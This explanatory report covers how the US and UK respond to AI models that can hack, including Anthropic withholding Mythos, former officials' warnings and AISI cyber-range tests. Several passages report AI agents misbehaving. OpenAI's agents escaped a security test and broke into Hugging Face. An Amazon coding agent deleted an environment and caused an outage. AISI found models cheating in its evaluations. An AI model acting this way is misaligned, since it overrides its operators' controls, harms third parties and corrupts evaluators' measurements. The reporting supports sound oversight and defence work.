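# How governments respond to AI models that can hack: warnings, coordinated defence and control of private developers

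## Who defends a country's networks, and where do AI companies come in?

Cyber defence means protecting computers, networks and the data on them from people who break in to steal, spy or sabotage. The owners of these systems do most of it. Hospitals, banks, power companies and government departments each protect their own, largely with software that other firms wrote, while the state issues warnings, sets some rules and pursues attackers. AI companies became part of this arrangement in 2026. A handful of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and the latest of these can find and exploit software flaws with little human help. Governments have since had to work out how to use such models for defence, how to prepare for attackers who have them, and how much say the state should have over the companies that control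 them.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. One of the best known, Heartbleed, was in OpenSSL, free software that a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt their traffic. OpenSSL let a computer check that another was still connected by sending it a short message and a number stating the message's length. The other computer then sent the message back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct, so anyone who sent a single letter and claimed it was 64,000 letters long got back the letter and whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

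OpenSSL's programmers released the faulty code in March 2012 and did not notice the mistake for two years. During that time Heartbleed was a zero-day, a vulnerability that has no fix because the people who could fix it do not know about it. The term refers to the zero days that defenders have had to prepare. In 2014 a researcher at Google and a team at the Finnish security firm Codenomicon found Heartbleed independently. Both arranged for OpenSSL's programmers to hear of it privately before the public did, a practice called coordinated disclosure. On 7 April the programmers released a public warning and a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability.

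A patch protects only the machines it is installed on, and publishing it shows attackers where to look for the flaw. Within days of the Heartbleed patch's release, an intruder had used the vulnerability to copy about 900 people's social insurance numbers from the Canada Revenue Agency. Code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability in this way is called an exploit.

An AI model can help at nearly every step, from finding a flaw to exploiting or patching it, and often the same skill serves both attackers and defenders. Finding a flaw means searching a great deal of code for one mistake, so a model that reads code quickly and well helps whoever looks first. Exploits are mostly the work of attackers, but defenders also write them to show that a flaw is serious enough to fix before others. A model can draft the patch, but someone who knows the software still has to check that the change breaks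 nothing else. Once the patch is out, an attacker can have a model compare the old code with the new and build an exploit that works against everyone who has not yet updated. Models help defenders less at this stage, because the speed of installation depends on the organisations that use the software. A hospital cannot restart its systems whenever a supplier publishes an update, and some industrial equipment never receives one.

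Specialists disagree about how much ordinary precautions still help. At a Washington event in May 2026, covered by the government-technology news site MeriTalk, Travis Rosiek of the data-recovery company Rubrik said that an organisation could be "fully patched, and it's not going to make a difference". That is true by definition of zero-days, though Rosiek's employer has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells an alternative to patching. Nick Polk, who works on federal cybersecurity at the White House budget office, replied in effect that strict control over who can log in still helps because an attacker has to get into the network first. Polk's point holds for flaws deep inside a network, but less well for one like Heartbleed, which affected machines that anyone on the internet could reach.

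### Why the state does not defend most networks

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would harm the public, such as power, water, hospitals, banks and telecommunications. In the CSIS paper *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, Andrew Faulhaber, a visiting fellow at the Washington think tank, notes that private companies own and operate most of it in the United States. Apart from some regulation, contracts and emergency powers, nothing obliges them to cooperate with the government. Operators of the main power grid, for example, must meet binding security standards, and pipeline companies have had to follow federal security orders since 2021, when criminals locked Colonial Pipeline's computers for ransom and the company shut down its fuel line. Electricity alone comes from more than 7,000 power plants on three separate grids. To defend all critical infrastructure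 directly, a government would need a legal right to enter thousands of private networks, and staff who knew how each of them worked.

Software ownership is a second obstacle. Normally, only the company that wrote a commercial operating system can repair a flaw in it at the source. Repairs to free software like OpenSSL may depend on a few programmers whom no government employs.

The US agency closest to a national defender is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which has shrunk since 2025. It can issue binding directives, for example to install a certain patch by a certain date, but only to civilian federal agencies. For a private water company, the same directive is only advice. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists CISA's tasks under a presidential order of June 2026,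 which reflect this limit. CISA is to issue directives for civilian federal systems and extend "tools and services" to states, local authorities and critical infrastructure. Faulhaber adds that CISA acts as national coordinator in a major cyberattack but has no clear authority to direct other parts of the government. Its directives govern the security of a department's own computers and give it no command over what the Department of Energy or the military does in an emergency.

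### April 2026: a company withholds its model

For decades, it was mainly intelligence services that could reliably find zero-days and turn them into exploits that worked against well-defended targets. Private brokers also bought and sold exploits, and a few firms built spyware for government customers. But few people had the skills to do this work, and governments were the main buyers.

In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it would not put its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general release because the model was skilled at hacking and finding vulnerabilities. It gave the model to selected defenders instead. CSIS reports that Anthropic, through Project Glasswing, offered $100 million in usage credits to more than 150 companies and the US government so that they could find and patch flaws in their own systems before attackers had anything similar.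 Before the announcement, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. A developer has commercial reasons to describe its product as powerful, so the warning proves little by itself, but withholding the model from most paying customers is stronger evidence because it means giving up revenue.

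Models had been getting better at this work for some time, with no sudden jump from harmless to dangerous in April. The change that month was that a private company judged its own product too risky to sell freely and chose who could have it, a decision governments were used to making themselves.

Faulhaber objects that Anthropic withheld most of the vulnerabilities it found from the public, which leaves other networks exposed. For unpatched flaws, this objection conflicts with the reasoning behind coordinated disclosure, because publication would also reveal the flaws to attackers. The objection is stronger for organisations outside the chosen group, which have to wait for others to find and fix flaws in software they all use.

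US officials have openly acknowledged the shift. At the May event, according to MeriTalk, Lorrie King of the White House's cyber office said that the capabilities of American companies "often outpace governments". Paul Lyons, a senior Pentagon official for cyber policy, expected the line between government and industry operations to blur. He spoke of passing parts of the military's mission to private firms while keeping some tasks with "a warfighter", but said that the Pentagon was still working out how to divide them.

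### Who can order, advise, test, prosecute or attack

Besides CISA, the most important American body is the National Security Agency (NSA). It collects intelligence from foreign communications and protects national security systems, the networks that carry military and intelligence secrets. These two jobs conflict when the NSA learns of a zero-day, because its spies may want to use the flaw while its defenders want it patched. US Cyber Command, a military command that works closely with the NSA, defends the Pentagon's networks and carries out attacks on foreign ones.

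The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) coordinates policy from the White House and advises the president, but has no authority to command other agencies. The FBI investigates intrusions, and the rest of the Justice Department brings charges. The Treasury is responsible for the security of the financial sector. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), puts the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for AI-related vulnerabilities and gives the NSA the lead on classified tests of what new models can do.

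A small centre at the standards institute NIST is responsible for unclassified testing. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes voluntary agreements with developers, evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assessments of foreign models. It lists no power to compel companies.

The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force, which President Donald Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. According to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026), the Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, and will also review how the government learns of breaches and hacks. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence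 Force'?* notes that the announcement did not specify the Force's authority. Some of its members have powers of their own. Andrew Ferguson, for instance, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court. As a group, though, the Force has so far worked by agreement. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in September. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year.

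Britain divides the work in a similar way. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations and leads the response to serious incidents. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the government's science and technology department, tests models that developers agree to share. GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence jointly run the National Cyber Force, which conducts operations against adversaries' networks. Under regulations from 2018, separate sector regulators can require operators of essential services such as energy, water and transport to fix security weaknesses, and can fine those that do not.

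| Body | Order | Advise | Test AI models | Prosecute | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Civilian federal agencies only | Yes | Helps design the government's tests | No | No |
| NSA | National security systems only | Yes | Yes, in secret | No | Breaks into foreign networks to spy |
| Cyber Command | Military networks only | Within the military | No | No | Yes |
| ONCD | No | Yes, chiefly the president | Helps design the government's tests | No | No |
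| Treasury | Can freeze foreign hackers' assets | Yes, chiefly banks | No | No | No |
| FBI and Justice Department | Through the courts | Yes | No | Yes | Can disrupt criminals' systems with a court's approval |
| CAISSI | No | Yes | Yes, by agreement | No | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | No power announced | Yes | No | No | No |
| NCSC (UK) | No | Yes | Works with UK AISI | No | No, but its parent GCHQ takes part in attacks |
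| UK AISI | No | Yes | Yes, by agreement | No | No |
| National Cyber Force (UK) | No | Within government | No | No | Yes |
| National Crime Agency and Crown Prosecution Service (UK) | Through the courts | Yes | No | Yes | Can disrupt criminals' systems |
| Sector regulators (UK) | Operators of essential services | Yes | No | Can fine | No |

### "Super intelligence" in official documents

American government documents from the autumn of 2026 onwards may use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence" or "AI". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports that on 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States should replace the term "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". A week later he signed an order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump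 issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, that requires executive agencies to use the new terms in letters, websites, reports and policy documents wherever the law allows.

Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, calls the phrase an existing term of art, and among AI researchers it refers to a hypothetical machine that surpasses people in every intellectual domain. The order instead gives "SI" the definition that US law already had for artificial intelligence, which Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set. That definition would cover a spam filter, so the term "SI system" in a federal document from after 29 September does not indicate how capable the system is.

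Statutes still use the term "artificial intelligence", and agencies need not rewrite older regulations, orders or contracts, so the old and new terms often appear side by side. NIST's centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 (NIST, 2025), and is now CAISSI, though its website still carries assessments under the older initials. The NSA's AI Security Center is now the Super Intelligence Security Center. In October the two centres and CISA published voluntary guidance on the "SI control incident", which National Law Review defines as a case where an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's controls.

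The Super Intelligence Force, which Clayton chairs, is easy to confuse with the Super Intelligence Task Force, a separate body inside the Justice Department. The department announced the task force on 5 November. It coordinates investigations and prosecutions and includes the FBI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, and it is the department's point of contact with Clayton's group. Press reports mix the two up. For example, Hindustan Times' *'Accuracy in language'* calls Clayton's group the Super Intelligence Task Force.

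The same article reports that the new term has not gained acceptance, and that Trump said on 28 November that the SEC would soon make it mandatory. The president's science adviser had until that day to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence", which could yet give the term a meaning of its own if Congress adopted it.

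## What have former officials warned of, and how much should the warnings count?

AI-enabled attacks are cyberattacks in which an AI model does a substantial part of the work. Many of the public warnings about them come from people who used to run American cyber defence. Reporters and legislators often ask for these former officials' views because they once read secret intelligence and can now criticise the government openly. Several also work for companies that sell AI or security products. By December 2026, enough time had passed to compare some of their warnings with events.

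### The warnings of February to August 2026

Axios published *The Big One* on 24 February 2026, more than a month before Anthropic announced Mythos. Axios had asked six former senior officials and one company founder what a major AI-enabled attack would look like and what worried them most. Leon Panetta, defense secretary from 2011 to 2013, feared that AI would help adversaries get into sensitive systems faster and turn off the power. He said they might also disable the backup systems, which would delay recovery.

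Paul Nakasone, who led the NSA and Cyber Command until 2024, described how an outage could happen by accident. A foreign state that had already broken into the systems behind food or water supplies might lose control of an AI agent, a program that works through a task on its own, and the agent might shut those systems down by mistake. Nakasone also pointed out that states expect the United States to retaliate for a deliberate attack, possibly outside cyberspace as well. Partly for that reason, the people Axios interviewed tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a planned attack.

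Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, warned that if AI systems both carry out attacks and detect them, a person may trust a machine's report too much and "push the Big Red Button". Michael Sulmeyer, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy until January 2025, was particularly worried about health care. He thought someone could already, in theory, have a model pick out vulnerable hospitals and then try to knock them offline.

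Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was the most certain of the seven. He called an attack on an unprecedented scale "assured", perhaps in one year or in five, and named Russia as a possible culprit because he thought it "more desperate" than China. Jen Easterly, who ran CISA until January 2025, was the most restrained. In her view, AI multiplies existing risks, such as insecure software and automation that people trust too much, rather than creating entirely new ones. She also said it makes attacks harder to spot.

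The following month, four former heads of the NSA and Cyber Command spoke together at the RSAC security conference in San Francisco. According to CyberScoop's *Former NSA chiefs worry American offensive edge in cybersecurity is slipping* (2026), they talked more about weaknesses at home than about AI. Nakasone said that the country had become "numb" to intrusions and that CISA and the NSA had lost ground in their work with private companies. Mike Rogers blamed the government for not being willing to use political capital on cybersecurity, and thought that no attack had yet hurt the country enough to change its behaviour. Keith Alexander worried about the country's handling of China, particularly in AI. Tim Haugh, whom Trump dismissed in April 2025, warned that China had already positioned itself inside the networks of American critical infrastructure.

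After the Mythos announcement, the warnings became more technical. On 14 April the SANS Institute (2026), a security training company, and three partner organisations released *The AI Vulnerability Storm*, a briefing for heads of corporate security. More than 60 people contributed to it over one weekend, including Easterly, Inglis and Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director. Their central claim was that the time between a vulnerability's discovery and its use in an attack had shrunk from weeks to hours. They advised companies to point AI agents at their own code that week, and to set up a permanent team for finding and fixing flaws within a year. Joyce (2026) added in *Getting "Mythos Ready" with your Defenses*, published on his own website, that comparable capabilities would spread within months to open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can run and alter.

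Two other former officials warned about organisations with little money. Haugh told a conference at Vanderbilt University in late April that poorly funded sectors would suffer most and would need federal help (Sabin, 2026, *Future of Cybersecurity*). He asked whether ONCD and "what is left at CISA" could present a plan that Congress would fund. Kemba Walden, acting national cyber director in 2023, argued in an article for Fortune that small firms and local water and power agencies cannot modernise their systems as large companies can, and called for urgent investment in them (Walden, 2026, *Former national cyber director*).

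The summer's warnings followed a July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's agents had entered its network after escaping from a security test. Nextgov's *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm* (2026) reports on a 5 August panel where Joyce compared the incident to the Morris worm, which spread by itself across the early internet in 1988 and disrupted thousands of computers. His successor at the NSA, Dave Luber, said that zero-days were no longer mainly a tool of states, and that ransomware gangs, which lock victims' data and demand money, could now acquire more of them and use them more freely. Joyce advised installing patches on internet-facing devices at once, without testing them first.

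### How the claims have fared

These warnings mix claims about what AI can do, how likely a large attack is, when it will come, whom it will hit and what to do about it.

| Claim | Type | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Easterly: AI multiplies existing weaknesses | Capability | Fits the Hugging Face break-in |
| Joyce: open-weight models catch up within months | Capability, date | Experts still expected it "within months" in late July |
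| Luber: ransomware gangs get more zero-days | Capability | Hard to check, as gangs hide their methods |
| Nakasone: a state loses control of an agent and causes an outage | Capability, target | A private developer lost control of agents, without an outage of food or water |
| Panetta: attackers cut power and disable backups | Capability, target | Happened in Ukraine in 2015 without AI |
| Sulmeyer: attackers use a model to pick hospitals | Capability, target | A related case of data theft predates the warning |
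| Inglis: people trust a machine's report and escalate | Likelihood | No public test |
| Hayden: an unprecedented attack is assured | Likelihood, date | Open until 2031 |
| Haugh and Walden: poorly funded sectors suffer most and need money | Target, remedy | No good figures on who suffers |
| Joyce: install some patches untested | Remedy | November's outages may show the cost |

Easterly's claim has held up best. Security specialists interviewed for Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) recognised the methods that OpenAI's agents had used, such as finding exposed systems, stealing credentials and moving between connected networks. Only the speed and scale were new. The agents also used a previously unknown flaw, but Easterly's claim covers unknown flaws in ordinary software. In March, Alex Stamos, a former security chief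 at several technology companies, described a harder case for her view. An AI system had found a flaw in Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet, and Stamos was not sure how a human could have found it.

Experts have also underestimated AI. Joyce told the August panel that he had once expected language models to help hackers mainly with phishing emails and faked images, audio and video. "And boy, was I wrong," he said. Stamos may have underestimated it too. *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) reports that he expected AI to produce sophisticated exploits on demand in perhaps six months or a year. Less than three weeks later, the SANS Institute was citing internal tests in which Mythos wrote 181 working exploits for flaws in Firefox, where the best earlier model had managed two. These tests are easier than attacks on defended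 networks, so they are not conclusive, but AI's ability to write exploits improved faster than Stamos had expected.

Forecasts of "months" are hard to prove wrong without a deadline, and none of the following gave one. In April, Joyce gave that period for open-weight models. In late July, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), experts again thought such models were months from being able to repeat what OpenAI's models had done. Serving officials use the same language. Regan's *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* (2026) reports that in June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that models able to overwhelm government and business defences were months away.

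Part of Nakasone's scenario came true in July, when agents escaped their operator's control and broke into another organisation. But the operator was a private developer, and the victim was an AI company, a kind of target nobody in the Axios interviews had mentioned. Sulmeyer's scenario already had a partial precedent when he described it. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, though to steal data for extortion and not to shut anything down.

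Panetta has warned of blackouts since long before AI could hack. In October 2012, as defense secretary, he spoke of a possible "cyber Pearl Harbor" in which attackers would shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. Fourteen years later, the United States has had no such attack. But Russian hackers did cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, and they also disabled the backup power at control centres, much as Panetta described to Axios. Engineers restored the supply within hours by operating switches by hand. Since states could do this without AI more than a decade ago, Panetta's warning lacks a reason why anyone would choose to do it now. One possible reason is that AI could give the ability to groups that fear retaliation less than states do.

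Events have not refuted Hayden's prediction either. He gave a range of one to five years, so the prediction remains open until 2031. If the chance of an unprecedented attack were 10% a year, nine months would pass without one about 92% of the time. At 50% a year, the figure would be about 59%. The absence of such an attack since February is therefore evidence only against the view that one was almost certain within months, which Hayden did not claim, and it does just as little to support his prediction.

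A newer forecast has a clearer deadline. On 22 November, *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that AI's strongest supporters and critics alike expected cyber disruption to become a way of life. According to a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Brace for More Outages* (2026), more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and cybersecurity unanimously expected constant and highly disruptive attacks on business and critical infrastructure over the next 18 months, until about May 2028. People could still disagree about whether the forecast has come true, because "highly disruptive" is open to interpretation.

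### Two readings of the November outages

The column followed ten days of failures in the United States. Microsoft services went down for a day, a technical fault halted flights nationwide for hours, and bank outages affected transactions. According to *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026), US officials said they had no evidence that the failures were connected or malicious, and they blamed the flight stoppage on an upgrade of old equipment.

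Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser until January 2025, suggests another explanation in Townhall's *Former National Security Official Offers Interesting Reason for Wave of Outages* (2026), which is that large organisations were using AI to find flaws in their own code and some of the hurried patches broke things. Shalev's *Former CIA Station Chief Says It's "Way Too Presumptuous" To Rule Out* (2026) reports that Sean Wiswesser, the former station chief, thought it "way too presumptuous" to rule out an attack so early. Wiswesser is right that investigators often need weeks to find an intruder, but that is not a reason to suspect one. Neuberger offered her account as an expectation, not a finding. Neither cited technical records from the affected companies, and their past offices do not help much in choosing between their accounts.

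If Neuberger is right about even a few of the outages, they matter for Joyce's advice about patches. Companies normally test a patch before installing it widely, because a bad one can do a lot of damage. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Joyce accepted that his policy would cause some outages, which he preferred to extortion by hackers, and he limited the policy to internet-facing devices. The balance is different for a hospital's internal systems, because a failed update may harm patients and the systems are harder for an attacker to reach.

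The June order gave CISA tasks that partly address what Haugh and Walden called for, but only Congress can provide new money. It is hard to establish whether poorly funded sectors suffer most, because small organisations may not notice or report a break-in. Rogers overstated his case when he complained at RSAC that the country had no "single major piece of cyber legislation". In 2022 Congress passed a law that directs CISA to make critical infrastructure companies report serious incidents.

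### What former officials add

Former officials can compare what a model does with what skilled people could do in secret. Joyce once ran the NSA's main hacking unit, so he knows how much time and talent it took to find a zero-day and build a working exploit. After one NSA exploit, EternalBlue, leaked in 2017, attackers used it to do damage around the world. When someone with Joyce's background says that models can now handle the technical stages of a break-in, they are drawing on experience that few academics or journalists have. Former officials can also be well informed about adversaries. Haugh's statement about China agrees with a public advisory of February 2024, in which American agencies reported that a Chinese group had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years.

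They can also say things that would get a serving official fired. Nakasone spoke of lost ground at CISA, an agency the administration was cutting. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said in November that the administration had cut CISA in half and that it had no confirmed leader, according to Shalev. However, former intelligence officials are bound by secrecy for life, so they may state a conclusion but cannot reveal the classified evidence for it. Some may also have personal grievances, as Haugh might after his dismissal.

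Legislators also listen to former officials. Issue One's *Nearly 20 national security experts call for "Congress to act urgently"* presents a letter to Congress signed by Panetta and one other former defense secretary, along with 16 former members of Congress. The announcement is undated but refers to the "Signalgate" scandal of March 2025, when senior officials mistakenly included a journalist in a group chat about military plans. The letter shows that former officials can put a case before Congress, but it should not count as a warning about AI, because it concerns staff cuts at CISA and foreign interference, and the announcement does not mention AI.

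### Old knowledge and new employers

The knowledge behind these warnings goes out of date. Former officials normally lose access to secret intelligence when they leave office, unless the government still needs their advice. In January 2025 Trump revoked the clearances of about fifty former officials, including Panetta and Hayden, over a letter most of them had signed during the 2020 election campaign. Everyone Axios interviewed had left government before the 2026 models existed. Their knowledge of a power grid or a Russian hacking unit may still be largely valid, but for the newest models they depend on published tests and on what companies tell them.

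Much of what the former officials said about Mythos relies on Anthropic's own figures. Walden writes that the model created exploits at the first attempt 83% of the time, and the SANS Institute gives a success rate of 72%. The two figures probably come from different tests, but neither Walden nor the institute makes clear which tasks were measured. Joyce's summary compares the 72% rate with a count, "twice", for the earlier model.

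Another problem with the briefing's most dramatic statistic is that it may exaggerate how much faster flaws are being exploited. According to the Zero Day Clock, a tracking project, the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2019 to less than a day in 2026. If the project groups flaws by year of disclosure, the 2026 average could not, by mid-April, include any delay longer than three and a half months, and part of the drop comes from leaving out flaws that will be exploited later.

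Outsiders cannot check some claims. CBN News' *Former DHS Intelligence Chief Warns AI Could Shrink Attack Planning* quotes John Cohen, who once headed intelligence at the Department of Homeland Security, as saying that plans that would have taken a decade to develop now take hours, but he gives no example. David Kennedy, a former NSA hacker who now works on security for private customers, told CNN that more than 30 AI agents had broken into one customer's network, stolen data and encrypted its files in 14 minutes. IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* notes that the customer remains unnamed and that nobody has independently verified the incident. Kennedy may have good reason to protect the customer, but the public still has only his word, as it does when a general refers to intelligence he cannot show.

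The warnings are also less independent than their number suggests. Nakasone spoke to Axios and at RSAC, and he leads an institute at the university that hosted Haugh in April. Easterly and Inglis gave interviews to Axios and then contributed to the April briefing, as did Joyce before his August panel. Axios also asked people what worried them most, which invites bad scenarios more than balanced forecasts. Agreement among these people partly reflects a shared career and shared sources.

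Some of the former officials now hold jobs that give them a financial interest in raising alarm. Nextgov/FCW confirms that Nakasone sits on OpenAI's board, which he joined in June 2024. Axios in February and CyberScoop in March introduced him without mentioning the board seat. Easterly is chief executive of RSAC, which runs the conference where security companies promote their products. Walden is president of the Paladin Global Institute, which belongs to an investor in cybersecurity companies. Kevin Mandia, the company founder whom Axios interviewed alongside the officials, was then starting Armadin, an AI security firm. By April he was its chief executive. Armadin builds AI agents that break into networks.

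The people who know this field best often have an interest in what they claim, but that does not make their claims false. Mandia knows what attacking agents can do because his company builds them. Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight than predictions of problems that the speaker's own product is meant to solve. Easterly made the mildest claim of the seven, although her employer gains from demand for security products. Nakasone called the Hugging Face break-in "an inflection point" for autonomous attacks, an unflattering description of an incident that OpenAI caused. He has also criticised the government's action against Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

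Sabin's *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other signatories issued a similar warning in an open letter in August. A board member's warning should therefore not count as outside confirmation of the company's. Better confirmation would come from people without a stake, or from tests that others can repeat. Some specialists are calmer. The SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things* is the organisers' account of a discussion of the Hugging Face incident that included Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's NCSC.

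### How much should people leave to machines?

Former officials broadly agree that defenders need AI, but disagree on how much authority to give it. In Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2026), which followed the February interviews, Mandia predicted that within five years AI agents would handle both attack and defence "with not a lot of humans in either loop". Inglis warned that people must keep reviewing what agents do, so that an organisation can tell afterwards who made a decision and why. Axios supported his point with a Financial Times report that an AI coding agent at Amazon's cloud service had decided to delete and rebuild an environment, which took part of the service offline for 13 hours.

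Joyce is closer to Mandia on speed: he said in August that attackers' agents search for weaknesses around the clock, while defenders wait for people to review alerts and approve updates. Alexander's view is more like Inglis's. At a government technology event in October, he said that trained people were the best way to catch bad data, according to MeriTalk's *Former NSA Director* (2026), though he was speaking about military intelligence. Cyber Command has so far kept people involved, and its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, told Sabin that it would never release a tool without human oversight.

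Part of the dispute goes away if the need for human review depends on the action. A machine that wrongly blocks one suspicious login causes little harm, and a person can reverse it in minutes. Deleting a system or striking back at a suspected attacker may be impossible to reverse, and an attacker could plant false evidence to provoke such a response. Inglis's worry about the red button applies most to retaliation, where a few minutes of human review would usually do little harm compared with a mistake. Joyce's worry applies to patches and alerts, where the same delay may let the attacker in.

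### One large attack or many small ones?

Panetta spoke of tools that could "paralyze a country". Mandia expected any "big one" to strike a few targets or a single industry, since an attacker gains nothing by using its best methods on everything at once. Other former officials, whom Axios does not name on this point, thought a series of smaller attacks could be just as dangerous if they wiped data on an unprecedented scale or shut down companies.

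The forecasts involve different attackers. A blackout across much of the country would look like an act of war, and Mandia told reporters in April that fear of American retaliation would probably keep hackers from causing one. Criminals who lock one company's files at a time run less risk of a military response and can make money from their attacks. Cheap and capable models would help these criminals most. Many small attacks are therefore more likely in the near term, though a large one could do more damage in a day than years of extortion.

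They also call for different preparations. Spare equipment, manual controls and emergency plans limit the damage of a blackout, but do little for a clinic that cannot afford to update its computers. The clinic needs the help that Haugh and Walden ask for, which may be slow to come. Rogers complained to the RSAC audience that Americans were starting to accept intrusions as "the price of living in the digital age", and a steady run of small attacks, none shocking by itself, gives politicians little reason to act.

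## How strong is the evidence that AI has changed the threat?

Tests of the models and attacks that have already happened are better evidence than former officials' predictions, though those predictions have some value. In a test, a model attempts a task on a simulated network. This can show what the model can do, but not whether anyone could do the same to a real organisation. An observed attack shows whether that was possible against one victim, though the victim often cannot tell how much of the work a model did. Governments and legislators may base their statements on secret evidence that is better than anything public, but outsiders cannot check that evidence.

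### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

UK AISI has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. Some of its tests are short puzzles that each check one skill. Others use cyber ranges, where a model has to link many steps together, as an intruder on a real network would. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one such range, The Last Ones, which imitates a company network. An attacker needs 32 steps to go from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would take 20 hours to complete them.

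In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, against 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker does not need a high success rate if repeated attempts cost little.

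The range was an easy target. Its builders had planted a chain of vulnerabilities in it, nobody defended it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks to which it already had access. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary computers rather than on that equipment. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that by May, Mythos Preview had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

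AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research section. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the network's protections, including a separate workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for malicious activity. AISI did not deliberately include a route to the target. The NCSC reviewed the design and did not find a complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba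 de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* (2026).

AISI published the results on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated fault cut a twelfth short. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 75%, twelve successes in a row would happen about 3% of the time. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

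GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released about two months before GPT-6 Astra, failed every time on the hardened range, while Astra, one generation later, succeeded every time. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly finished The Last Ones, a weakly defended range. A good result on a weakly defended range therefore did not predict success on a hardened one.

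How the Astra models reached the target also matters, because AISI had reported in July that it found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats can score highly without having the skill being tested. On Zero Energy, AISI saw the models form hypotheses about services they did not understand, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools. No earlier range had produced this behaviour, which makes it less likely that the models were only repeating methods from their training data.

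### What Zero Energy leaves open

The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team to read the alarms and respond. Staff on watch at a company would have a good deal of time to notice an intruder who needs 15 hours. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable team, and do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

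The results also show little about whether the models could break into the network from outside, because a misconfigured router let them reach internal systems from the start. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI describing this as "a position of assumed compromise". In the next version, AISI plans to start some runs outside the network and others inside it.

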